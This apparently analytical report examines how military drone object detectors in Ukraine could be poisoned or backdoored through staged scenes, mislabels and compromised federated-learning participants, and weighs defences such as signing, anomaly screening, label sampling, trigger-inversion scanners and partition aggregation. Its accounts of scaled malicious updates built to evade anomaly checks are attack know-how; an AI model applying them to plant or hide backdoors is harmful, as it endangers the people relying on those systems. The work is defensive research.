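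Without such arrangements, a partner can still test the finished model. Britain can already do this in its Defence AI Model Arena, which assesses suppliers on how their models perform. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* announces a competition there on military object detection, with feedback from live exercises. The competition should expose a detector that is bad at finding tanks, but it is much less likely to expose a backdoor, because a British exercise would contain the trigger that activates it only by chance.

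Admission rules don't fill this gap. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine requires that an applicant have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, own no business there, be under no Ukrainian or international sanctions, and neither be based nor operate in occupied territory. These rules are useful because they could keep out a Russian front company, but they apply to the companies that use the data. The footage comes from front-line crews, and volunteers and outside companies have helped to label it, so a developer that meets every requirement can still train on a mislabelled decoy.

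The government describes the platform's security mostly in terms of access. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a secure environment in which partners work without direct access to the dataset. Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko promised "safe and high-quality model training" on the same terms, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Neither these statements nor the ministry's announcement of the admission rules mentions a security standard, an auditor or an error rate for the labels. The ministry may well run audits that it doesn't publicise, but an ordinary security audit would mainly check whether outsiders can break in or take data out. The dataset could pass such an audit with thousands of wrong labels, because an honest crew can upload a misleading scene through a properly secured account.

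### How copies lose their history

Provenance is harder to track once a frame has been copied. Suppose a labeller marks a plywood decoy as "tank". One developer crops the frame to fit his model, shrinks it and saves it in another format. Another merges it into a dataset with broader classes, where "tank" becomes "armoured vehicle". If the labeller later corrects the original, both copies will still have the wrong label.

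The copies are hard to find. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Software that looks for visual similarity can recognise a resized image, but it may also match the hundreds of nearly identical frames around it in the video. Each copy therefore needs to carry the original's identifier, and every developer who changes the copy has to preserve it.

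Lost provenance can also make one source look like several. If the same video reached a company through DELTA, social media and a commercial library, a developer might think that three separate sources had confirmed its label for a new vehicle, and would give the clip three times its proper weight in training.

A locked platform avoids some of this by keeping the footage in one place. Its operator can correct a label once for every later training run and record which frames each company used. These advantages don't extend to EView, companies' own recordings, or data that Ukraine gave allies before it opened the platform.

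### Recalling bad data from allies

If Ukraine discovered a poisoned batch in Avengers Labs, someone would have to find the models already trained on it, tell their owners, and replace those models on drones in several countries.

At Dataroom's average of almost eight models per company, 30 Ukrainian and 12 British companies would have more than 300 models to check, including any experimental models that never flew. If Ukraine had a record of which frames each model was trained on, it could narrow the list in minutes. Otherwise, it would have to warn everybody or test every model for a fault it might not fully understand.

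Under the British declaration, Britain and Ukraine may share the partnership's results with other trusted allies if both agree. If Britain gave a model to a third country, Ukraine might need Britain to pass on any warning about bad data. The declaration creates no duty to report bad data or withdraw a model. The Ukrainian ministry's announcement about Denmark mentions no such duty either, although the access agreement itself might include one.

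Secrecy could also slow the warning. A notice that described the trigger would help allies test their models, but if it leaked, Russia would learn that Ukraine had found the attack and could switch to another. Listing only the frame numbers and affected model versions would reveal less. Partners could act on that notice without knowing the reason if they had agreed to beforehand and kept an older model to roll back to.

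Allied models may need to stay subject to recall for longer than Ukrainian ones. A Ukrainian unit that trains each model from scratch on its last four batches of footage will drop bad frames within weeks, even if it never notices them. An ally that trained a model on the same frames that month and installed it in stored drones could still have the fault years later.

### Sharing updates instead of images

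Federated learning would let units or allies build a common model without pooling their footage. Each participant trains the current model on its own images and sends only the resulting change in the parameters to a central server. The server averages the changes and returns a new model to everyone. The agreements with Britain and Denmark don't describe this arrangement, but it would suit countries that don't want to hand over their video.

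For 20 equal participants, one parameter changes from v to

v + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀) / 20,

where each d is the change that one participant proposes. If one unit has honestly trained on footage the enemy staged, its change counts for a twentieth of the total, so there is some dilution, as with pooled images. But an enemy who controls a participant's computer can send any number he likes. If 19 units propose a change of 0.1 and the compromised unit proposes 20, the average is about 1.1, which is 11 times what the honest units wanted.

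In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020) used this kind of scaling to replace the shared model with their own. An attacker who took part in a single round could immediately make the backdoor work 100% of the time. They also trained the malicious update to look normal to software that checks for unusual updates. This attack requires control of a participant's training process, which an enemy who is only being filmed doesn't have. Federated learning therefore makes an infiltrated unit or company far more dangerous, while adding little to the danger of staged scenes.

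Robust aggregation is meant to limit that power. The server might cap the size of each change, drop the most extreme ones, or use the median instead of the mean. In the example the median is 0.1, so the compromised unit has no effect. The defence is weaker against several attackers who make small, coordinated changes. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg tested an attack with 20% of participants corrupt, the equivalent of four units in a group of 20. They planted backdoors in small image classifiers despite the robust methods available then, and without reducing ordinary accuracy.

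Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues were more optimistic in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022). They found that simple defences that need little computation made federated learning highly robust in practice against attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. But they considered commercial systems with huge numbers of participants, such as phones, where an attacker could realistically control only a tiny fraction. Among 20 military units, one compromised unit is already 5% of the participants. The paper's main results also don't cover backdoors.

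Robust aggregation also has a particular drawback in war. The first unit to film striped trucks will send an unusual but legitimate update, and a server that takes the median will discard it. The other 19 units then have to encounter the trucks themselves before the shared model learns to account for them. The server's operators could request the first unit's images and inspect them, but federated learning was chosen to avoid such requests.

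## Checking the data before training

A unit can check footage from its own drones or from a shared collection before training on it. The enemy may have influenced the scene being filmed, the image file, the label or the choice of frames, and each check covers only some of these. Files are the easiest to protect, because ordinary computer security already provides much of the protection they need. It is hardest to guard against staged scenes, because the footage itself is genuine.

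### Signatures and source records

For the first check, the camera or the crew's ground station can compute a hash of the drone's video file as soon as the crew saves it, then sign the hash with a secret key stored on the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this device signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. An enemy who breaks into the archive can't swap a frame unnoticed, and one who has stolen only a crew's password can't upload forged video that passes the check.

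The main official advice on checking training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA (the US civilian cyber-defence agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends digitally signing the original data and having each person who changes it sign the new version. A cropped or resized frame becomes a new database entry, with the change on record. Developers check the database's certificate when they start a training run. If the check fails, they stop the run and audit the whole database.

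None of this shows that the tank was real, because a camera will also sign a picture of a plywood tank. The NSA similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed notes on a media file's origin and edits, don't by themselves establish that the content is true. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) adds that hashes and signatures only confirm that data matches the source's version, so they can't detect changes made before publication. A video that Russia staged for social media would pass these checks as long as nobody altered it after it was posted.

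Signing is also difficult on cheap drones. Commercial quadcopters generally have no secure place to store a key, and crews often lose drones. If the key is on the drone, whoever recovers the wreck might be able to use it to sign forgeries. It is safer to keep the key on the ground station and cancel it if the station goes missing. Streaming software may also recompress the video on its way to DELTA, and the resulting file would no longer match the original signature. Signing would therefore probably start at upload, which leaves the earlier steps unprotected.

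The signature is more useful with a source record of which crew, drone and camera filmed a frame, when, in which clip, and who or what drew the boxes. The NSA recommends a signed log that only accepts additions, so that no single person can secretly rewrite a file's history. It also advises checking that records are complete and consistent before training. This may be difficult in Ukraine, where, according to Euromaidan Press, data is often scattered across databases and units.

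A unit that keeps source records can limit how much any one source contributes. If the hypothetical unit accepts at most 100 frames per clip, an enemy who could have supplied 1,500 of its 5,000 new frames with 50 seconds of video would have to appear in at least 15 clips. This reduces his influence on which frames are chosen, although he can still drive past more drones to appear in more clips. But when only one crew has filmed a new camouflage pattern, the limit would make the unit discard most of its evidence of that pattern.

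### Near-copies and odd-looking frames

The NSA recommends removing near-duplicates because they skew training. Software can find them by shrinking each frame to a small grid of light and dark squares and comparing the grids. Without this step, a truck filmed for one minute at 30 frames per second could appear in the training data 1,800 times. The check does little against an enemy who supplies varied footage, and a drone circling a parked truck creates some of that variety by filming it from all sides.

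The NSA also recommends software that looks for anomalies, data points that differ statistically from the rest. TNO built AutoDetect for this purpose, and it is the closest published example to the military case. AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is called the reconstruction error. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs should have a fairly small reconstruction error on ordinary scenes and a large one on unfamiliar patterns.

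Liezenga and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a large collection of everyday photographs. For each image, AutoDetect averages the error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels and keeps the highest average:

score = max over all squares of [(sum of the errors of the 625 pixels in the square) / 625].

To decide which scores are suspicious, the researchers ran the autoencoder on 99 clean images of vehicles and fitted a bell curve to the errors for the squares in those images. AutoDetect flags a new image if the error for its worst square is above a cut-off on that curve. The user chooses the cut-off, and the researchers suggest the 95th percentile or higher.

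The researchers measured the result with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the military images, AutoDetect reached 0.941, compared with 0.902 for PAD, an existing detector of suspicious patches. The gap was much larger on the everyday photographs, at 0.965 against 0.633. PAD needs no clean reference images, so a unit that has none could still use it, but it was so slow that the researchers ran it on only part of the larger collections.

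The test favoured AutoDetect in several ways. Every test image appeared twice, once clean and once with the same digitally added patch. The patch was 25 pixels wide, the same as the squares. On the everyday photographs, the AUROC fell to 0.802 with a 20-pixel patch and 0.527 with a 15-pixel one. A symbol painted on a tank would probably be too small in drone footage for AutoDetect to notice. A patch with a picture of a banana was also harder to detect than the others. The researchers didn't test whether a detector trained on the remaining images would be free of the fault.

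AutoDetect is meant to catch altered files and, if it works on real paint, vehicles that have been physically marked. Its developers don't expect it to do well against poisoning without patches, so wrong labels and ordinary decoys would get through. It also depends on the 99 reference images being clean, although a person can check them in a few minutes.

### When most alarms are false

A test in which half the images are poisoned says little about how much work the alarms would cause in practice. The AUROC itself doesn't depend on the poisoned share, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If the software finds a fraction d of poisoned frames and wrongly flags a fraction f of clean ones, and the poisoned share is p, then the share of flagged frames that are poisoned is

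dp / [dp + f(1 − p)].

The table assumes that d is 90% and f is 10%, and applies these rates to the hypothetical unit's batch of 5,000 new frames.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned frames | Flagged frames | Flagged frames that are poisoned | Poisoned frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in TNO's test | 2,500 | 2,500 | 90% | 250 |
| 10% | 500 | 900 | 50% | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 540 | 8.3% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 504 | 0.9% | 0 or 1 |

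If 1% of the frames are poisoned, the software flags 45 of the 50 poisoned frames and 495 clean ones. At ten seconds per frame, one person could review all 540 in 90 minutes, which a unit can fit into two weeks. At the same rates, the software would flag 540,000 frames in a collection of 5 million, the size of the Avengers Labs collection. Reviewing them would take 1,500 hours, or almost nine months of full-time work for one person, but the platform would need to do this only once for its old frames. For a company that requests 50,000 frames, the review would take about 15 hours, which is manageable if someone is allowed to look at the flagged frames.

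The assumed rates are somewhat better than TNO's military result. If the scores of clean and poisoned images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with TNO's AUROC of 0.941 would find about 82% of poisoned images at a 10% false-alarm rate. Detection would probably be harder still on drone footage.

A unit that skips the review and deletes everything the software flags could lose the frames it wanted the model to learn from. Losing 495 clean frames out of 5,000 would hardly matter if they were a random selection, but anomaly software flags what looks unusual. In TNO's tests, the easiest patch to detect was a chessboard, whose stark contrast is rare in real scenes. Frames showing Russia's black-and-white striped trucks might be flagged for the same reason.

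Source records can speed up the review, because poisoned frames are likely to come from a few clips. At the assumed rates, a clip of 50 frames would produce about 5 flags if all the frames are clean and 45 if all are poisoned, so the reviewer can start with the clips that have the most flags. The real difference would be smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and false alarms would also cluster. A reviewer can spot a pasted square in ten seconds but may need longer to recognise a good decoy.

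### Evidence from outside the picture

To catch a staged scene, a unit needs information that the picture doesn't contain. The NSA recommends comparing sources. Its example for web data is to trust an image and its caption only if many websites carry the same pair, because an attacker would then have to corrupt all of those sites. This works less well for drone footage. Several of the crews that send video to the OCHI archive may have filmed the same field, but a single decoy can fool all of their daylight cameras.

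A different kind of sensor is more useful. A thermal camera may show that a "tank" has no warm engine, although a real tank also cools down when parked and the enemy can put a heater in a decoy. Ukraine also collects large amounts of data from acoustic sensors and electronic-warfare equipment, according to Euromaidan Press. Because Shahed drones are loud, microphones could help confirm that a frame labelled "Shahed" shows a real one, but they can't do much for a frame of a parked truck. The unit would also need accurate times and positions to match the recordings to the frames, which is another reason to keep good source records.

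When one drone hits a target and another films the result, the video sometimes shows whether the target was labelled correctly. If it shows splintered plywood, a labeller can change "tank" to "decoy" in every earlier frame of that target. This is one of the few checks that can correct a mistake about what was actually there. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that DELTA records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day.

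Strike records are biased, though, because crews attack what a person or a detector has recognised. A vehicle that the detector has learned to overlook is less likely to be hit and recorded. Strike assessment should therefore be much better at exposing decoys that the unit labelled as tanks than at exposing a backdoor that hides real tanks.

### Paying for a second label

A second opinion also helps with labels, but labelling is expensive. An AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that there is plenty of raw footage but it is hard to get enough properly labelled and cleaned data. He said that getting this data and training the model are always the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work. In his experience the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company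 Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and credited his system's performance partly to training on "millions" of videos.

The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples when there are few of them, which partly supports Hipp's side. This should help only against attacks that depend on the share of the data that is poisoned, and spending money on more frames leaves less for checking the ones already collected.

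Suppose, for illustration, that drawing boxes takes one minute per frame. Labelling 5,000 frames then takes 83 hours, and having a second person label them all independently takes another 83. Having the second person label only a random tenth takes about eight hours. If a bribed labeller has mislabelled 20 frames, the chance that this sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The check only works if the second labeller doesn't see the first one's boxes and nobody knows in advance which frames will be checked.

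A sample can also show whether the whole batch has a labelling problem. Liezenga and colleagues note that manual inspection could reveal an attack like theirs, which needed wrong labels on at least 20% of the data. At that rate, a random sample of 50 frames would include about ten with wrong labels. If only 1% of frames have wrong labels, a reviewer must check about 300 frames to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and at 0.1%, about 3,000. One wrong label doesn't prove an attack, because honest labellers make mistakes too.

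Having a second person label the data is a good check on bribed or careless labellers, and a reasonable one on misleading notes from a stolen account. It adds little when both labellers see the same convincing decoy, so a second labeller who has the thermal video or later strike footage is more useful than one who has only the same frame.

### Holding back new sources

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping external data on isolated systems, running automated tests on it for malicious content and poisoning, and moving only data that passes to internal systems. The centre's change log, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), shows that this quarantine advice was new in March 2026.

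Social-media video and footage from a new crew account are obvious candidates for checking. Commercial libraries are too, though less obviously. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) describes Enabled Intelligence's Ukrainian footage as ready for training. A customer who trains on it as is relies entirely on the company's labelling. Relabelling 300 random frames first to check the labels would take relatively little work.

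Waiting also gives other evidence time to arrive. The NSA discusses Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert false text just before one. The NSA suggests randomising the order of the snapshots or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Either way, the attacker has to keep control of the text for longer. A drone unit could hold footage from a new source for one retraining cycle. During that time, a second drone might pass over or someone might hit the target. The unit could also avoid collecting training frames on a predictable schedule.

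Quarantine helps against staged uploads and newly compromised accounts. It doesn't help when the unit's own trusted crew films a staged scene, and a patient enemy can upload genuine footage from a stolen account until the unit stops quarantining that account's uploads. Quarantine is also most inconvenient when only a new source has pictures of a new camouflage pattern. The unit could then release the footage early, after a person has looked at every frame.

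### What a frontline unit could follow

The NSA's sheet was meant for readers including defence contractors and owners of national security systems. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov cites it in its article on the manipulation of defence data. The closest thing to a successor is the Australian guidance on AI supply chains, first published in October 2025. Agencies from eight countries, including the NSA and its counterparts in South Korea, Japan and Singapore, backed the March 2026 revision. It states that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but without identifying a victim or a military case.

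Neither document was written for a unit that labels video in a dugout, so the table below gives our judgement of which parts such a unit could use.

| Recommendation | What a frontline unit could do | What needs a ministry or platform |
|---|---|---|
| Sign files and changes | let the upload software do it | issue and cancel keys |
| Keep source records | note crew, camera, clip and labeller | run a tamper-proof log |
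| Remove near-copies | run software on each batch | find copies across units |
| Screen for anomalies before every training run | review a few hundred flagged frames | screen the whole archive |
| Quarantine outside data | keep it on a separate computer | run isolated servers and tests |
| Use certified storage and quantum-resistant signatures | very little | almost everything |
| Demand certification from suppliers | very little | write it into contracts |

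With the invented figures used above, reviewing the flagged frames and relabelling a tenth of the batch would take about ten hours per cycle. A unit with a full-time labeller could manage that, but one whose pilots label video between missions probably couldn't. Such a unit might do better to check only the frames of new or rare targets, since attackers have reason to poison those.

Companies that train on Ukraine's central platform can do even less checking themselves because they cannot inspect the frames, so the platform has to do most of it. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, the platform's security follows guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and major firms audit it every year. This partly answers the question the ministry's announcements left open, but the article doesn't mention audits of the labels. Hershkovitz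 recommends that government agencies require provenance controls when a dataset is created, not only when a model goes into service. For Ukraine, that would mean applying them at upload, before anonymisation removes the details.

The NSA's advice on telling drift from an attack could mislead a combat unit. The NSA says that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift, while sudden, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. At the front, the enemy can cause a sudden drop by repainting its trucks in a few days, without touching anyone's training data. An enemy that adds 50 poisoned frames to every batch would cause a slow decline, or none that ordinary scores reveal. A unit that follows the advice may therefore suspect poisoning when the trucks have only been repainted, and mistake real poisoning for drift.

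## Checking the model before release

Poisoned frames that get past the data checks end up in the next model's training data. The developer can still catch the damage by testing that model before crews fly with it. Ordinary tests are good at revealing a drop in a detector's performance but bad at revealing a backdoor.

### How much a held-out set can prove

The basic check is to run the new model on a held-out test set and count its misses and false alarms. Software that processes thirty frames a second gets through 5,000 frames in under three minutes. Labelling takes much longer. At one minute per frame, the rate assumed earlier, one person would need about 23 hours to label 1,400 new test frames.

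The strength of the result depends on the number of independent trials. If a model fails with probability f each time, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The label samples described earlier rely on the same arithmetic. This rule is more useful for rare, serious errors, such as marking a civilian bus as a tank, than for missed vehicles, because a detector that finds 70% of targets will miss some vehicles in a test of that size.

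Frames from the same clip are near-copies, so they can't be counted as independent trials. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per clip and r measures how alike the results within a clip are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 14 clips of 100 frames and an r of 0.3 (an invented value), the 1,400 frames count as about 46 independent ones.

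### Comparing the new version with the old one

A unit mostly wants to know whether the new version is worse than the one it would replace. Suppose the old version finds 70% of targets and the new one 65%. If the developer tests each version on its own random sample, he needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

targets per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference between equally good models at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size. The answer is about 1,400 targets per version.

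Running both versions on the same frames requires fewer targets, because only the targets on which they disagree affect the comparison. If 8% of targets are found only by the old version and 3% only by the new one, about 340 targets are enough for the same reliability.

An overall score can hide a sharp drop in one class, so the developer should also compare the versions by class and by condition, such as tanks under nets or trucks at night. Some of these groups will have few test pictures. In the made-up collection with 400 pictures of one air-defence launcher among 50,000 frames, a test set made from a tenth of the collection contains about 40 of those pictures. With 40 launcher pictures to test each version, the comparison would reliably detect only a fall as large as one from 70% to around 40% in the launcher score. Collecting more pictures may not help much, because the enemy has few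 launchers and hides them, and new frames may show the same vehicles again.

Comparing many classes and conditions also produces false alarms. Ten classes in five conditions make 50 comparisons, and at the 5% level two or three of them will look significant by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the number of targets needed for each comparison from 1,400 to about 3,000. For a rare class, a drop in the score is better treated as a reason to look at the individual frames than as conclusive evidence.

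### When the test set shares the poison

Developers often create a test set by setting aside random frames from the footage they are about to train on. If the enemy has poisoned that footage, the test set will probably be poisoned too. Suppose 500 frames in the hypothetical unit's batch of 5,000 show marked tanks labeled "truck", and the unit sets aside a random tenth of the batch for testing. About 50 of the 500 test frames will then have the wrong label. A detector that has learned the backdoor will match the label on all 50 by calling the tanks trucks, while a healthy detector will be marked wrong for calling them tanks. The poisoned model could score up to ten percentage points higher, and a developer choosing between the two would pick it.

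A safer test uses footage from crews and dates excluded entirely from training, with labels from people who did not label the training set. A test set fixed last year can't contain poison that arrived this month, but it also lacks this month's camouflage. A unit therefore needs an old test set to check that the model has kept its abilities and a new one to check what it has learned.

A fixed test set also becomes less reliable if developers keep choosing whichever model scores best on it. Reese and colleagues faced this problem in TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, because contestants could repeatedly submit software for scoring on the same hidden test set. The organisers kept a second hidden set to check whether this had skewed the scores. In the submissions they examined, scores on the two sets were similar, although some software had clearly memorised its training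 examples.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

Ordinary testing cannot rule out a backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the test set, a poisoned detector can produce exactly the same outputs as a clean one, whether the set has 300 frames or 3 million. A rare trigger will probably be absent from a small sample and can go unnoticed in a large one. If one vehicle in 10,000 carries a certain symbol, a random sample of 300 vehicles has a 3% chance of including it. A sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance, but a detector with 70% recall would miss about 9,000 of those vehicles anyway, so a few more misses caused by the symbol would not stand out.

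A targeted stress test compares the detector's results with and without a suspicious feature, such as a mark on a vehicle. The developer can add the mark to existing images or paint it on one of his own vehicles and film the vehicle with a drone. This takes few trials if the backdoor is strong. Suppose the detector normally misses 30% of vehicles and a mark raises this to 90%. If the developer films ten independent views with the mark and investigates whenever the detector misses the vehicle in at least eight, he will notice the mark's effect 93% of the time and raise a false alarm for about one harmless mark in 600. If the mark raises misses only to 50%, he will notice its effect about 5% of the time.

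It is hard to know which marks to test. However, an enemy who controls only the scene has to show the trigger to a drone before the model can learn it, so the trigger must appear somewhere in the training footage. A developer can collect unusual symbols, paint patterns and attachments from those frames and test each one. A hundred marks with ten views each would make 1,000 test images, which a person could prepare in a day or two. The method fails if the trigger looks ordinary, such as a common net hung in a particular way. On Avengers Labs, the platform would have to collect and test the marks for the companies.

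### Scanning the model itself

Backdoor scanning searches for a hidden fault without advance knowledge of the trigger. TrojAI, which began in 2020, tested scanners by having contestants' software estimate which models in a set were clean and which were poisoned. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

Weight analysis examines the model's parameters without running the model on any images. Software computes statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and extreme values, and compares them with those of many models known to be clean or poisoned.

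Trigger inversion software takes a few clean images and searches for a patch that makes the model give the wrong answer when added to them. If a small patch does this very reliably, the model probably has a backdoor. ODSCAN, the programme's main inversion tool for object detectors, picks a pair of classes, places a patch near objects of one class, and adjusts the patch until the detector reports the other. It restricts the patch to polygon shapes because an attacker in the physical world is more likely to use a patch than to change the whole picture.

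The table shows the results for object detectors. The scores are AUROC values, this time for telling poisoned models from clean ones.

| Method | 2022 contest | 2023 contest | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis with a linear classifier | 0.90–0.96 | 0.51–0.56 | not given |
| Weight analysis with summary statistics | – | 0.75 | about 34 hours for all models in the contest |
| Trigger inversion with ODSCAN | 0.95 | 0.93 | a few hundred seconds per model |

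The 2022 contest used two detector designs and one dataset, while the 2023 contest used several of each. The linear method's performance fell from excellent in 2022 to little better than chance in 2023. This drop matters for models retrained at the front, because their dataset changes with every update. ODSCAN held up much better and is fast enough to be practical. Older scanners needed about 50 hours per detector, when the contest allowed ten minutes, because they tried too many combinations of class, position and patch.

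Weight analysis also takes a lot of preparation. The linear method learned from 144 example detectors in 2022 and 121 in 2023. At two hours of training per model, the invented figure used earlier, a unit would need about ten days on one graphics card to build 121 of its own. It would also have to guess what the enemy's backdoors are like and put similar ones in some of these models. In a much simpler test on small pictures of clothing, 20 example models were enough for a score above 0.95, so very small networks may need less preparation.

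As with image screening, most alarms would be false if poisoned models are rare. Under the bell-curve assumption used there, a scanner with ODSCAN's AUROC of 0.93 would catch about 79% of poisoned models while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. A unit that scans 26 updates a year, one of them poisoned, would get two or three false alarms, and only about one alarm in four would be real. With trigger inversion, the unit can check an alarm by running a stress test with the recovered patch, whereas weight analysis produces only a probability.

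Scanning is also unreliable when the defender doesn't know the attack's form. *BEAGLE* (2023) found that an inversion technique that works on one attack may not work on another. Reese and colleagues report that scanners built for image models often fail on language models, and that contestants had to do substantial work to adapt their methods. Even among image classifiers, scanners that did well in one contest often did badly on models from another, although some later entries worked on several.

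Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, report that existing scanners do not work reliably on attacks in which one trigger affects every object in the scene, the kind TNO tried on military vehicles. Their tool, DistScan, examines the many overlapping boxes a detector proposes before it removes duplicates. A backdoor shifts the mix of classes among those boxes away from the mix in the training set, even on clean images. On everyday photographs, DistScan's average accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method. It is unclear how well this would work on combat footage, because fine-tuning on a batch with an unusual number of trucks might also shift the class mix.

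### Natural Trojans and incomplete repairs

A scanner can also flag natural Trojans, which are weaknesses a model develops without an attacker. In a military example from Reese and colleagues, an enemy builds a football pitch on a base because the model has learned to associate pitches with schools.

To measure how strong these natural faults are, the programme's evaluators searched for patches that would fool clean traffic-sign classifiers. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of the small patches placed on the signs worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. A strong backdoor therefore stands out from natural faults, but a weak one may not. The success rate of TNO's attack on vehicle detectors never exceeded 52%, well within the range of faults that models develop by accident.

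Some protective measures may increase false alarms. In several contests, the clean models that scanners flagged most often had gone through heavier adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images. The repair that Dunnett and colleagues tested also uses such images, so scan results may be harder to interpret after a unit repairs a detector this way.

When a scan finds a backdoor, repair is possible but uncertain. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success rate it removed by the share of ordinary accuracy it preserved. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and keeps 95% of the accuracy scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One method for image classifiers scored above 0.9, but its developers had trained it on 288 models, half of them poisoned. The top entry on a leaderboard for language models scored 0.52. None of these methods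 guarantees complete removal. Organisations with large, expensive models may have to accept an incomplete repair, but a small drone detector is cheap to replace, so a unit can discard it and roll back to an earlier version.

### Are small drone models easier to scan?

Backdoors may be easier to detect through weight analysis in the small networks that run on drones. A large network has many parameters it barely needs, so a backdoor can spread across them in tiny changes, while a small network has to make larger changes to learn the same fault. In one TrojAI experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as the models got larger. They also argue that a hard task leaves a network less spare capacity in which to hide a backdoor. Finding half-hidden vehicles from a moving drone is hard, and a network that fits on a $50 module is small.

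The same researchers caution that the scanner needs more training examples for larger models, and that different network designs are not strictly comparable. Size may therefore explain only part of the difference. To fit a model onto a drone, developers also often store its parameters at lower precision or remove some of them. This compression can hide a backdoor's statistical traces or create similar ones in a clean model. A unit should scan the model before compressing it, then check that the compressed version gives nearly the same outputs.

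Small detectors should also be quicker to scan by trigger inversion, because each trial patch takes less computation to test. Military detectors may have fewer classes to search as well. A detector with 80 classes has 6,320 possible pairs of original and false classes, while one with ten classes has 90. But nobody appears to have tested scanners on detectors from actual drones, so small size is at best a modest advantage.

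### Training on separate parts of the data

A developer can limit how much any one training image affects the system's output, instead of searching for poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) divides the training set into parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each image determines which part it joins, so adding a poisoned image can't move other images to different parts. The models then vote on how to classify each new image.

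One added or deleted training image affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning class has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result can't change as long as the number m of poisoned images satisfies

2m < a − b.

Suppose the hypothetical unit divides its 55,000 frames into 25 parts of about 2,200 each, and the models classify a vehicle as a tank by 20 votes to 5. Poisoning any seven frames would not change that result. Unlike a scan, this guarantee holds for every possible trigger. But it covers only that one picture, and the classification could still be wrong.

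Seven frames is about a quarter of a second of video. But the method's developers report protecting at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images. By the formula, that requires more than 1,000 models, because even a unanimous vote protects against slightly fewer images than half the number of models. With that many models, the unit would have about 55 frames to train each one, which is probably too few for a useful detector.

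The unit could get a stronger guarantee from the same 25 models by assigning whole clips to parts instead of single frames. By the same arithmetic, the guarantee would then cover seven poisoned clips, however many frames each contained. Assigning all of a crew's footage to one part would extend it to seven crews. This works only if the parts are fully separate. If one poisoned detector pre-labelled all the footage, or all 25 models started from the same poisoned base, the fault could affect every model's vote.

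The researchers also describe a version that defends against wrong labels. Each model trains on all the images but uses labels only from its own part of the data, which gives considerably stronger guarantees. This version assumes the images are trustworthy, so it would help more against a bribed labeller than against staged scenes.

Total training time stays about the same, because 25 models trained on 2,200 frames each process as many frames as one model trained on all 55,000. Running all 25 takes 25 times as much computing as running one, which a cheap drone module can't provide, and each model is less accurate because it has seen less data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains each model on several parts of the data, some of them shared with other models, which strengthens the guarantees but requires training more models.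 *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested the basic approach on a larger scale than earlier work, but on pictures only 64 pixels wide.

These methods classify whole images, and a group of detectors would also need a rule for deciding when their boxes mark the same object. For now, the methods are probably most useful as a check. A ministry could run the 25 models on a server and have people look at frames where the vote differs from the drone model's answer.

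### Trying the model at the front

In parallel running, the new model processes live video alongside the old one, but operators see only the old one's results. DELTA is well suited to this because it already runs its detector on servers. A cheap drone may not have enough computing power to run two models at once, but its crew can run the new model on recorded video later.

People need to review only the objects on which the two models disagree. If the models mark 3,000 objects in a day and disagree on 10% of them, one person can review those 300 in 50 minutes, at ten seconds each. This reveals false alarms and weaknesses that the test set didn't cover, but not vehicles that both models miss or a backdoor that both have learned. The comparison model should therefore predate any footage the unit now doubts.

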